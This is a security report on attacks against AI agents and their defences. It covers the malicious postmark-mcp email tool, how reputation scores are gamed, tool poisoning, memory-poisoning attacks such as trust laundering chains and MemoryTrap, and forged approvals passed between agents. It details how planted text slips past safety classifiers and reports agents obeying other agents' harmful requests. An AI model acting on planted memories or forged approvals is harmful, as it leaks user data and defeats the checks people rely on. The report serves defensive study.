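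Exact matching for commands means splitting a line into individual commands, checking each one, and asking the user about anything the software can't interpret. The record should also include what the command acts on, such as the files it may search. This prompts the user more often, and it still doesn't protect completely, as Zhang and colleagues found with the agent that matched exact commands.

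A permitted destination that can relay or publish data needs limits on what it receives, which many filters don't provide. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's network sandbox checks the domain but not the traffic, so allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's may let data out. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, gives the same warning about its own filter.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a narrower arrangement for the web version of Claude Code. The agent's Git traffic goes through a proxy, an intermediate server that holds the real GitHub credential. The proxy checks each request, for example that the agent is sending changes only to the branch the user chose, then adds the credential and forwards the request. The agent can still use GitHub, but it can't use that credential to copy a company's code into a stranger's project.

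OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) applies a similar idea to URLs. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites wasn't enough, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Its agents instead check the exact URL against an index of public pages, which a separate program builds without access to any user's conversations. The agent can load a URL automatically if it is in the index. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning, which OpenAI says can include the information the agent is about to send. A URL that contains a customer's email address is unlikely to be in the index, so this check would probably have stopped the automatic image requests in ForcedLeak, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, whoever owned the domains.

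Some data could still leak through the choice of URL. If an attacker published 1,000 pages and got them all into the index, each automatic request would reveal which page the agent had picked, so two requests could convey a six-digit login code. Sending a list of 10,000 email addresses this way would take roughly 100,000 requests, which a company would be much more likely to notice.

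## Reputation scores and software that turns malicious

In September 2025 an agent tool called postmark-mcp began secretly copying its users' email to its developer. The tool was an MCP server that let agents send messages through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its first fifteen versions did only that, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every message. Koi, the security company that reported the change, called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

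The postmark-mcp tool turned malicious about two days after its first release, though Koi warns that a tool can be "legitimate for months" before it turns. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, from which it guesses that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the tool. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and nobody knows how many of those led to regular use.

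Users had other reasons to trust it. The developer had a real-name profile and 31 other packages on npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers download code. The package also had the same name as Postmark's official server on GitHub, and Koi says the developer copied that server's code. Postmark said it had never published an MCP server on npm and had nothing to do with the package.

### The checks that postmark-mcp avoided

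According to Koi, MCP servers often bypass a company's usual vendor assessment and don't appear in its software inventory. They also get past the filters that check outgoing email for confidential data. A developer who has seen a tool work, or heard a colleague recommend it, has little reason to ask for any of these checks.

Several of the checks in an agent pipeline would have missed the theft even if they had run. The model chose the recipient, subject and text of each email, and the tool's code added the extra address afterwards. A user who approved each email would have seen nothing wrong. The hidden copy travelled inside an ordinary request to Postmark, a permitted destination, so a filter on outgoing connections would have let it through. The theft required no change to the tool's description, so checking the description's fingerprint wouldn't have caught it either.

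Someone had to examine the new code before it ran. Koi, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says the software it sells flagged version 1.0.16 because the tool's behaviour had changed.

The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, and it was gone from npm by 25 September, but installed copies kept forwarding email. A public database of malicious packages listed it on 26 September (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025), nine days after the harmful version came out. As with certificates, the warning helped only users whose software checked for it.

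### Turning a record into a score

Users judged postmark-mcp informally, but many systems turn past behaviour into a number. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula for online markets that is still a convenient way to see how such scores behave:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of good acts and s the number of bad ones. The score estimates the probability that the next act will be good. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and seven good acts and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. (For display, the paper stretches the scale to run from −1 to 1.)

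Suppose a platform lets a tool run without review while its score is at least 0.9. A tool with 200 good acts and no bad ones has a score of 201/202, or 0.995. After 21 bad acts, its score is 201/223, or 0.901, so it still runs without review. The 22nd bad act lowers the score to 0.897, below the threshold.

The score falls so slowly because the formula gives an act from last year the same weight as one from this morning. The beta model assumes that each party has a fixed probability of behaving well (ElSalamouny, 2009). That is a poor assumption for software, because its owner can replace it overnight.

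Jøsang and Ismail therefore added a *forgetting factor*, which shrinks the old counts each time a new act is recorded. If the factor is 0.9, r settles near 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. The score levels off at 11/12, or 0.917, however long the good behaviour lasts. One bad act changes the counts to r = 9 and s = 1, and the score drops to 10/12, or 0.833.

The drawback is that the score also recovers quickly. After k further good acts it is:

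(11 − 0.9^k) / 12

This passes 0.9 when k reaches 16. An email tool could manage 16 honest messages in a morning.

| | No forgetting | Forgetting factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Good acts a newcomer needs to reach 0.9 | 8 | 16 |
| Score after 200 good acts | 0.995 | 0.917 |
| Bad acts in a row before the score falls below 0.9 | 22 | 1 |
| Good acts needed to get back to 0.9 | 6 | 16 |

A patient attacker can exploit a reputation score, with or without forgetting, by doing harm only while trusted and then behaving well until the score recovers. In the long run, about one in ten of the attacker's acts can be harmful without forgetting, and about one in 18 with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Forgetting prevents the long burst of harm, but it reduces the steady rate by less than half.

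A smaller factor makes the score react more sharply, but it also lowers the highest possible score. Even with a factor of 0.9, a platform that required a score of 0.95 would never trust any tool.

### The first harmful act

Neither version can stop the first harmful act. Until then, an attacker's tool has the same counts as an honest tool with the same history, so the formula gives them the same score. Changing the threshold or the forgetting factor only changes how long the attacker has to wait.

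The count of bad acts also rises only when somebody notices the harm. Each time postmark-mcp sent an email, it reported success to the agent, whether or not it had copied the email to the tool's author. If a platform had counted each successful email as a good act, the tool's score would have kept rising during the theft.

### Buying trust with cheap good acts

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. The paper describes reputation as something that can be "cashed in" by a fraudster.

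One remedy is to give more weight to feedback on expensive transactions. Suppose each $1,000 of sales counts as one good act. A seller with 200 honest sales at $5 each then has r = 1 and a score of only 0.67. Reaching 0.9 takes $8,000 of honest sales, which is an obstacle but still a good investment for someone hoping to steal $135,805. Partners can also fake expensive sales to each other. The paper proposes discounting feedback from people with poor reputations, but that wouldn't have helped much here, because the men praising each other had good reputations.

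Good behavior takes even less effort in software. The developer of postmark-mcp copied Postmark's code to get a working product and published fifteen versions of it in two days.

A single reputation score is too broad, so a platform could sensibly keep a separate score for each kind of access. A thousand weather lookups then wouldn't qualify a tool to handle passwords. Separate scores wouldn't have exposed postmark-mcp, though, because it earned its reputation by sending email and then used the same access to steal email.

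### Fresh identities

A developer with a ruined reputation can start again under another name. Under the forgetting rule above, a tool that does 22 harmful acts in a row needs 37 good ones to get back to a score of 0.9, while a newcomer needs only 16 to reach it.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem as a game in which strangers meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Players with permanent names can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if changing names is free, a cheater can return as a newcomer each round and earn 2 every time.

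Players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues". An established player cheats a newcomer, who has to accept it and loses 1 instead of earning 1. A player who cheats and then changes names therefore gains 1 in this round but ends up 2 worse off in the next, which isn't worthwhile for anyone likely to stay in the game. Honest newcomers suffer the same loss. Friedman and Resnick proved that no rule can do much better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes.

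Distrusting newcomers would be especially limiting for agent tools, because nearly all of them are new. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. The oldest entry was eleven months old, and the median server had one star on GitHub, where users star projects they like.

Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives. One is to charge a fee for each new name, but the fee also keeps out honest people who can't afford it. The other is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*, a pseudonym that an issuer grants only once to each person in a given community. The pseudonym needn't reveal who the person is, but someone the community expels can't come back under another. For AI agents, the issuer would have to tie the identifier to the operator, because an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes.

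Permanent identifiers would make punishment last, which should discourage some attackers. They can't help when someone with a good reputation uses it once for a large theft, or when somebody steals that person's account. Kraishan notes that attackers have taken over the accounts of people who maintain older software libraries and then released malicious versions.

### Inherited reputation

An attacker can also exploit someone else's reputation. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records that a package called mcp-server-postgres was added to the same database of malicious software in June 2026. The package used the name of the official server for the Postgres database, without the publisher's prefix. It ran code as soon as someone installed it and sent the computer's name to an outside server. The attacker didn't need to publish harmless versions first to build trust, because the package's name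 already suggested the official server.

Windows has had similar trouble with reputation checks for years. Its SmartScreen and Smart App Control features use a program's reputation to help decide whether to let it run. In 2024, researchers at Elastic Security Labs published several ways to bypass them.

*Reputation hijacking* is the technique closest to a borrowed name. The attacker uses a trusted program to carry out harmful instructions. The Hacker News (2024) gives the example of AutoHotkey, a program that runs scripts. AutoHotkey deserves its good reputation, but that reputation is not evidence that the scripts it runs are safe. Saved command rules in coding agents have the same gap when they allow a test command regardless of what the test script contains.

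The researchers also described *reputation seeding*, which resembles the postmark-mcp case. The attacker releases a program that looks harmless, waits for it to earn a good reputation, then uses it to do harm. According to SecurityBrief UK, Smart App Control labelled new programs as reputable after a brief period. The researchers could also change parts of some trusted files without affecting their reputation. Windows may have compared files by similarity as well as by exact hash, which would give it the same weakness as a semantic cache.

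In September 2024, Microsoft fixed one of the flaws the researchers reported. Specially made shortcut files could remove the mark that tells Windows a file came from the internet, which let the file avoid the reputation check. Seeding and hijacking are harder to patch, because in both cases Windows may be reading the program's reputation correctly.

Elastic's Joe Desimone still described reputation checks as "a powerful layer for blocking commodity malware", in a report quoted by Dark Reading's *Attackers Use Multiple Techniques to Bypass Reputation-Based Security*. That seems right, since much ordinary malware arrives as a file nobody has seen before. Reputation checks are good at stopping such files but much weaker against an attacker willing to prepare.

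### How common poisoned tools are

Researchers trying to measure how many MCP servers are dangerous have gotten very different results for *tool poisoning*, which means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source servers. They reported tool poisoning in 5.5%, although they scanned only a subset for it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers running on the internet in July 2026. Kraishan searched the code of every registry server whose code was available.

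| Study | Servers checked for tool poisoning | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | A subset of 1,899 open-source servers | 5.5% |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 servers running on the internet | 11.4% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers from the public registry | 0% |

Chance can't explain the gap. If 5.5% of the servers in Kraishan's search had contained poisoning that the search could recognise, it would have found nearly 800. The studies looked at different groups of servers, and their scanners probably counted different things. Kraishan's scanner looked for fixed patterns, such as orders to hide an action from the user, so it would have missed instructions in disguised wording. Scanners can also produce false positives. When Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's other findings by hand, only 56% were real, and for one type of flaw only 17% were. The zero is good evidence that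 crude poisoning is rare in the registry, and the two higher figures are best read as counts of suspicious descriptions.

None of the three figures measures how many tools resemble postmark-mcp, because its harmful line was in the code and a scan of tool descriptions would have passed it. Snyk recommended that the tool's former users run the same scanner as Hasan and colleagues, but acknowledged that this attack had used ordinary code.

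Accidental flaws appear to be much more common than malice, and they can be just as useful to an attacker. Hasan and colleagues found general security flaws in 7.2% of servers, most often exposed passwords or keys. Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% have a serious weakness, usually because they accept connections from anyone.

Some flaws appear only when an agent uses several tools together. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) analysed 90,200 tools from 10,121 servers and reported 27,123 findings. The researchers checked 150 of them by hand and confirmed 124 in a sandbox. In one case, an agent could get around a restriction by writing a file with one tool and running it with another. Each tool could have a clean record, so scoring tools individually would not reveal the danger.

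GitHub stars are the closest thing most MCP servers have to a reputation score, but they are a poor guide to security. In Kraishan's data, the scanner flagged a serious weakness in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers. The worst group was the second-least popular tenth, at 18.6%, and the groups in between followed no clear order. Among servers of the same size and age, those with more stars had fewer weaknesses, but popular servers also tend to be larger, and larger servers had more weaknesses.

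### What registries and users can do

A reputation score is useful only if the software that earned it is still the software in use. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51% had changed their description, software packages or web address. About 41% had made at least one change without changing any of their identifying names. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. According to *Exposed by Design*, operators treat MCP servers as short-lived services rather than stable ones, which leaves little time to build a record.

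The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it can't show whether one has changed. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep every version of each definition and publish the differences in machine-readable form. An agent could then warn the user about a change instead of silently accepting it.

Kraishan also found that 370 servers had moved to a different web host while keeping their names. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan would require users to approve a server again after such a move. Only about one update in 84 included a move, so the extra approvals shouldn't tire users much.

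Users can *pin* a tool without waiting for the registry. Their software then records the exact package and host it first used and raises an alarm if either changes. Pinning version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have protected a user from the update, but someone who first installed the tool on 18 September would have pinned the malicious version.

A ten-day waiting period would have protected both of them, because version 1.0.16 would have become eligible for installation on 27 September, after the package had disappeared. With a seven-day wait, a company could have installed it on 24 September. Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime, and it delays security fixes. A company could make an exception for urgent fixes, but an attacker can call a malicious update urgent, so someone would still have to read the code.

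## Poisoned long-term memory in agents

A tool's reputation comes from other people, but many agents also write their own trust records. They keep notes between sessions about user preferences, company rules and how earlier tasks went. If an attacker gets a false statement into those notes, the agent may rely on it for months without the attacker doing anything more. Researchers call this *memory poisoning*.

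### How an agent remembers

At the start of a session, an agent with long-term memory retrieves stored items that look relevant and adds them to the model's input. It does the task and then writes new items for later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four triggers for these writes. The agent may write because a text contains an instruction to remember something, or because it has standing instructions to save anything useful. It may also write when it condenses a long conversation into notes or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases, the model selects what to keep.

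An agent usually loses track of a memory's source when it writes the memory. The model already has trouble telling its user's words from an outsider's, and it may write the memory in its own words. The agent then typically saves the memory without checking it or recording a source.

Suppose that in March the accounts agent reads an invoice whose small print says head office has exempted this supplier from second approvals. The agent saves that as a company rule. In May an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier. The input detector could have flagged the small print in March, when it was part of an outsider's document. In May the detector scans only the employee's request, which is harmless, and the exemption comes from the agent's own memory. Even a detector that also scans retrieved memories would find an ordinary policy statement, with nothing to show that the supplier wrote it.

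### Attack routes and success rates

Dash and colleagues tested six ways of planting a memory in two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using 3,240 test cases. Each agent did a task that involved planted text, and the researchers checked whether the attacker's instruction had reached the agent's memory. They then opened a new session with a related request to see whether the agent followed the instruction. In the table, "stored and used" is the product of the two success rates.

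| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open order to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| An order that takes effect when the user next agrees to something | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| A claim repeated until it seems important | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| A plausible false fact | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
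| A false record of a past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| A bad step in a reusable procedure | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | 58% | 36% |
| Average | 34% | 5% | 67% | 43% |

The choice of agent mattered more than the choice of attack. Hermes saves memories more readily than OpenClaw and loads them into the model's instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memories only when the model initiates a search. But saving and recalling freely also makes memory useful, so designers who copy OpenClaw's more restrictive approach give up some of that benefit.

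The exact rates may not carry over to other systems. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers also supplied the planted text directly, labeled as external, instead of letting the agent fetch it.

The best of the four prompt-injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of the attacks with visible instructions or similar warning signs, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, records or procedures. Adapting that detector to memory poisoning didn't help. A false statement about a company's payment rules has the same form as a true one, so a detector would need access to the rules to tell the two statements apart.

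### The trust laundering chain

Research on memory-poisoning attacks began with AgentPoison (2024) and MINJA (2025). AgentPoison plants records that the agent retrieves when a request contains a hidden trigger. The attacker needs access to the embedding model used for memory search. In MINJA, the attacker only needs to send queries to the agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that such attacks assume impractical access to either the memory store or the agent itself.

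In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a more common kind of access, permission to upload a document. Their pipeline had three agents that shared one memory store. The first agent retrieved company policies, the second summarised what they required, and the third wrote a report for executives. The store held 90 genuine background documents, and each search returned the top three matches. After each session, the pipeline saved the agents' outputs to the store.

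The attacker adds one document, written as a compliance policy, that leads the agents to write a report containing information real policy forbids, such as customer or patient numbers. The researchers call this sequence a *trust laundering chain*. The safety classifiers pass the document on upload, and the store saves it with no label to distinguish it from the company's own policies. Later searches return it because it covers the subjects the agents ask about. The agents then follow it as policy, and the classifiers pass the report.

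The researchers tested 70 such documents. They set aside five because the main model leaked the identifier even without them. For the other 65, adding the document raised the share of outputs containing the identifier by an average of 69 percentage points on the main model, and by 51 to 64 points on four other models. In 59 of the 65 cases, the main model's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. The size of the effect depends heavily on the counting method. A literal search for the forbidden field found it in 19% of outputs, while a count that included an AI judge's verdicts gave 88%.

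In a longer test of 14 of the most effective documents, the share of safe outputs fell to about a fifth of its starting level within five sessions and stayed there through session 20.

Four classifiers checked each document on upload and on retrieval, then checked the finished report. One of them, AprielGuard, was trained specifically on memory poisoning, yet it flagged nothing in 508 checks. According to the paper's abstract, none of the four flagged anything, but the detailed results show that the two general-purpose classifiers flagged 20% and 30% of the finished reports.

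Ahad and colleagues argue that the policy wording gets the documents past the classifiers. But when they rewrote five of them as blunt orders, AprielGuard still missed four. The misses may therefore be due more to the request itself, which looks harmless, than to the wording. A general classifier has no access to one company's rule against customer numbers in its board reports.

### What session logs can show

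A compliance team that finds customer numbers in a report may conclude that the model is misaligned, meaning that its training has left it inclined to break the rules. If the cause is a document planted in the agent's memory, the document remains after the company retrains the model, and the leak returns. Ahad and colleagues argue that anyone who audits only the model cannot avoid this mistake. According to their theorem, any series of session logs from a poisoned pipeline could also have come from a misaligned model with clean memory.

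The proof compares two pipelines. The first has a sound model and the poisoned document. The second has harmless filler in the document's place and a model trained to leak equally often. By the paper's own definition, each log records the retrieved text R, the outputs O and the classifiers' verdicts V, so the two logs are:

poisoned memory: (R with the planted document, O, V)

misaligned model: (R with the filler, O, V)

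O and V can match, but R can't. The proof avoids this problem by treating the retrieved text as uninformative, since the planted document looks like real policy. But an auditor who compared the retrieved policies with the company's official ones would find that the company never issued the planted document.

The proof also has a smaller error. It gives the filler an embedding of the same length as the planted document's, but its conclusion that searches would rank the two equally doesn't follow, because similarity depends on an embedding's direction.

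The theorem also covers *red-teaming*, testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. But a tester who ran both models with an empty memory would see the leak stop in one and continue in the other. The theorem still holds for outputs and verdicts alone, which can't separate the two causes. This matters for companies that keep no other records.

The researchers also ran three automated methods of tracing failures on 64 cases of confirmed poisoning. One attributed every failure to the model, which is the result the abstract reports. Another attributed half to the model and half to memory. The third classified the role of memory as ambiguous in all 64, which an investigator could reasonably take as a reason to inspect the memory.

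Their own alternative removes one stored item at a time and reruns the pipeline until the leak stops. This found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 clean ones. With 91 documents and three runs for each, the search could take 273 runs, but it starts with the documents agents retrieve most often, so it should usually finish much sooner.

### Tying authority to origin

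A record of where each memory came from would make such searches easier and might prevent some attacks. Ahad and colleagues added an "external" label to every uploaded document and had the software delete phrases that prescribe data fields whenever an agent retrieved a labelled document. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks in one test. In another test, with two of the models, it blocked only 1 of 16 attacks on health records, although every label had survived. The defence failed there because deleting the phrases didn't stop the models from naming patients. An attacker could also reword the phrases. And if an agent summarises a labelled document, the summary is stored without the label, as the company's own text.

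Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, starts from this last problem and describes three ways outside text can lose its origin. The agent can paraphrase it into a note. A trusted tool can repeat it, as when an accounting system returns a bank account number that someone typed in from an invoice. Or the attacker can plant the same claim in several places so that the sources seem to confirm each other.

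Louck's defence restricts how a memory can be used based on the channel it arrived through, regardless of its wording. Memories from the user or an approved tool can justify an action such as a payment. The agent's own notes can inform an answer. Outside content can't justify an action, and neither can anything derived from it, including the output of a trusted tool that took it as input.

Outside information is sometimes correct and useful, so the defence lets the agent act on it if at least two independent trusted sources, such as an internal supplier register and the bank, confirm the value. Otherwise, the user can approve the exact action. This approval works once and becomes void if the payee changes.

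The proof covers a small model of this system with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. A program checked all 3,270 states the model could reach and found none in which outside content caused an action without confirmation or approval. Louck extends the result toward larger systems with an argument checked partly by machine and partly by hand. The proof and its extension both assume that the software labels every origin correctly.

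Louck also tested the defence on eight models from 2025 or earlier. Their age matters little, because the check runs outside the model.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate but unconfirmed actions that ran without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracing what each memory derives from | 0% | 47% | 0% |
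| Binding authority to origin | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defence also stopped all 1,152 attempts based on four published attacks, which succeeded 38% of the time against undefended agents. Louck reports no loss of usefulness, but only for legitimate actions that two trusted sources had confirmed. The last column shows the drawback. If a small supplier's bank details appear only on its invoice, an employee has to approve the payment. Without the rule that lets two sources confirm a value, the agents' success on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%. Nobody has measured how often two independent sources exist in an ordinary company.

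The proof also assumes the user's approval is reliable. Anthropic's testers noticed a dangerous command only about one time in seven, so users would probably approve some poisoned payments. Louck acknowledges other gaps. An attacker who controls two independent trusted sources can defeat the two-source rule, and did so 67% of the time in a test. The software also has to work out which memory supplied a value, and part of the study did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. The defence also doesn't stop a poisoned memory from biasing an answer.

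### Demonstrations and observed abuse

The best-documented real attacks aim to bias an assistant's answers. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotional memories. Many were in "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked the assistant to summarize the content and to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free software for making such buttons was available.

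These were real attempts, but Microsoft didn't measure how many succeeded. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several of the behaviours in its own Copilot. Ahad and colleagues cite the 31 companies as victims of memory poisoning, but those companies made the attempts.

A memory that calls a website trustworthy is a trust record, and it can be too broad. Microsoft points out that many of these sites have comment sections, so an assistant that trusts the site may also trust whatever strangers post there.

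Louck's defence doesn't cover biased answers, and it probably wouldn't help here even if it did. The planted request arrives in the user's input box, so software that labels a request's origin by its channel would presumably record it as the user's own.

Cisco's MemoryTrap demonstration showed that a malicious software package could rewrite Claude Code's memory files once a user had trusted a project and let the agent install the package. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of those files into the model's basic instructions. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret key, it recommended a source file shared by the whole team and gave no warning. The package also changed settings so that the memory feature would turn back on if the user disabled it.

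Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by taking user memories out of those basic instructions, so the memories carry less authority. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts a machine's user, and therefore any script that user runs, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. Anthropic has a point, since a malicious package can already steal files directly. But with poisoned memory, the bad advice continues after the user removes the package, and it looks like the agent's own opinion. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) also describes the poison spreading between users, but Cisco's own account demonstrates the attack only for one user.

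Some reported memory-poisoning attacks were research demonstrations or hypothetical scenarios. Dash and colleagues list attacks on Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock as real-world incidents, but security researchers carried out both. In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint described a threat model, with no known victims, in which an agent recalls hidden web text as fact weeks later, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

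### Whether deleting old memories helps

Microsoft advises users to delete memories they don't recognise and to consider clearing all memories if they have clicked a suspicious link. Deleting a single entry works only if the agent hasn't already copied it into another entry, while clearing everything removes the copies too.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured this copying in five memory systems. They planted one poisoned text in one tool result during an agent's first session and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. Whenever a later session retrieved the poison, they recorded whether it came from the original entry, a copy or both. The table gives the results for attacks tuned to each system.

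| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the poison | Share of those that included a copy | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 63% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 37% | 9% |
| Letta | 72% | 54% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 46% | 21% |
| Memora | 93% | 52% | 30% |

The third column shows roughly how much poison would survive if someone deleted the original entries after the copies had formed. In Letta, about half of the poisoned retrievals would still have contained poison. For attacks that the researchers hadn't tuned, the share was between 18% and 40%. Deleting the originals sooner would leave less poison, because fewer copies would exist. But the test kept retrieved memories out of the text it saved, so an agent that saves whole conversations would probably make more copies.

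Some effects can outlast the poisoned entry in other ways. In three of the cases Ahad and colleagues studied, one model kept naming patients after the researchers removed the planted document, apparently because of the clinical vocabulary in its accumulated outputs. Hermes can revise its saved procedures each time it uses them, and Dash and colleagues warn that later steps may come to depend on a poisoned step, which would make it hard to remove without breaking the procedure.

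Automatic expiry has a similar weakness if each copy gets a new date. Suppose memories last 30 days, the agent retrieves a poisoned one 20 times in that period, and it writes the content into a new note one time in ten. The expected number of copies is:

20 × 0.1 = 2

Each poisoned entry leaves two copies on average, so the poison spreads even though every entry expires on time. If memories last seven days instead, the agent retrieves each entry about 4.7 times and makes an average of 0.47 copies of it, so the poison eventually dies out. A shorter limit can stop the spread if it brings the average number of copies per entry below one and the attacker doesn't plant the text again.

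Deleting by age also has a drawback. Clearing out old, harmless memories could make recent poison easier to retrieve, because it would have less competition. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before adding the poison, the poison surfaced much less often. In Letta, it fell from 56% of later tasks to 8%.

It would be safer for each copy to inherit the origin and expiry date of its source memory. The software can't tell from a paraphrase which memories the model used, so it would have to assume that a new note draws on everything the agent read in that session. If one web page was untrusted, every note from that session would count as untrusted too, including the accurate ones.

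## Forged approvals passed between agents

When several agents share a job, one agent's output often serves as another's permission to act. An attacker can poison this trust record by forging the approval or misleading the agent that issues it. Agents tend to trust what other agents tell them. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested carried out a harmful request when another agent made it.

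Safin and colleagues, whose signed approvals appeared in the opening section, ran the fullest test of what happens when such an approval is false.

### Four agents and one approval

In their four-agent pipeline, a supervisor assigns the work, a researcher gathers information, a validator decides whether an action is acceptable, and an executor carries it out. In the accounts office, the researcher would read the invoice, the validator would approve the payment, and the executor would send the money. An attacker who can't reach the executor may still be able to influence it through an agent with less access.

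The researchers built the pipeline in LangGraph, a widely used framework for connecting agents. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found in *Delegation Without Trust* that LangGraph has no authorization checks by default, so developers must add their own. Safin and colleagues added two tests that an action must pass before the executor performs it.

One test checks a token sent with the approval, which is valid for one task and one use. The token's signature is a short code computed from the token's contents and a secret key. The software recomputes the code with the same key and checks that it matches the signature, that the token belongs to the current task, and that the token has not been used.

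In the other test, a separate policy program ignores the approval and checks the requested action against the rules. The program never reads the documents that the researcher retrieved, so nothing written in them can directly affect its decision.

The experiment used 60 tasks covering 13 types of action, some legitimate and some unsafe. It ran them three times with one model and compared an honest pipeline with two attacks. In the first attack, poisoned entries in the agents' shared memory led the validator agent to issue false approvals. In the second, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval and passed it on.

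### When the validator approves everything

Poisoned memory led the validator to approve every unsafe action, with or without the two tests. All of those actions ran without the tests, but none ran when both were in place. Because the attacker held the signing key, only the policy check could have blocked them.

That perfect score rests on fewer distinct cases than it seems to, because a policy program normally returns the same result for the same action, and repeated runs of a task add little evidence. The published percentages fit a split of 36 legitimate tasks and 24 unsafe ones, which would mean about 24 distinct chances to fail. The team also wrote the tasks and the policy, so the policy may have been fitted to the tasks. A second policy, written independently to give each agent only the access it needed, produced the same result, which makes this less likely.

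### When the approval arrives in a document

The validator never accepted the fabricated approval in a retrieved document. But the document claimed authority so conspicuously that the validator became stricter overall and also rejected 49% of the legitimate tasks, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the office. The 49% averages only three runs, so its 95% interval is wide, from 28% to 70%.

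The researchers then added an observer, which removes such claims before the validator reads the text. The share of legitimate tasks rejected fell to 7%. But without those claims to trigger rejections, the validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe actions, or about three of 72 if the split above is right. The policy check stopped those too.

This trade-off is worthwhile only because the pipeline also has a policy check. If the pipeline had relied on the validator alone, the observer would have made honest work easier but let some attacks through. The forgeries were also easy to detect. In a separate test on 60 clean and 60 doctored inputs, the observer classified all 120 correctly, but a forger who wrote more discreetly would be harder to catch.

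### What a signature can prove

A signature is much more useful against an attacker who doesn't have the key. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells agent security, built a similar token system and sent it 200,000 random or altered tokens, none of which it accepted. That many guesses would have been enough to guess DNS's old 16-bit identifier, but it is tiny compared with the number of possible values of a modern signature, so the result mainly shows that the software had no obvious bugs. The system also rejected expired tokens and tokens altered to grant more access. It did accept a stolen token from an attacker who could also present the victim's identity.

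This kind of signature uses the same key to sign and verify, so any component that can verify an approval can also forge one. DNSSEC avoids this by using separate keys for signing and verifying. Even without the key, an attacker can get a false approval signed by misleading a validator that can obtain a signature for whatever it approves.

A valid signature also does not establish what an action will do. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) presents a token that binds an approval to the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. Applied to 118 recorded runs of Claude Code, the token blocked every case in which one agent used an approval given to another. It made almost no difference when the approved command stayed the same but had a wider effect than the user expected. For example, a user approves saving one set of changes to a project, and a script already in the project adds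 other files. This happened in nine of 20 runs, and every field in the token still matched.

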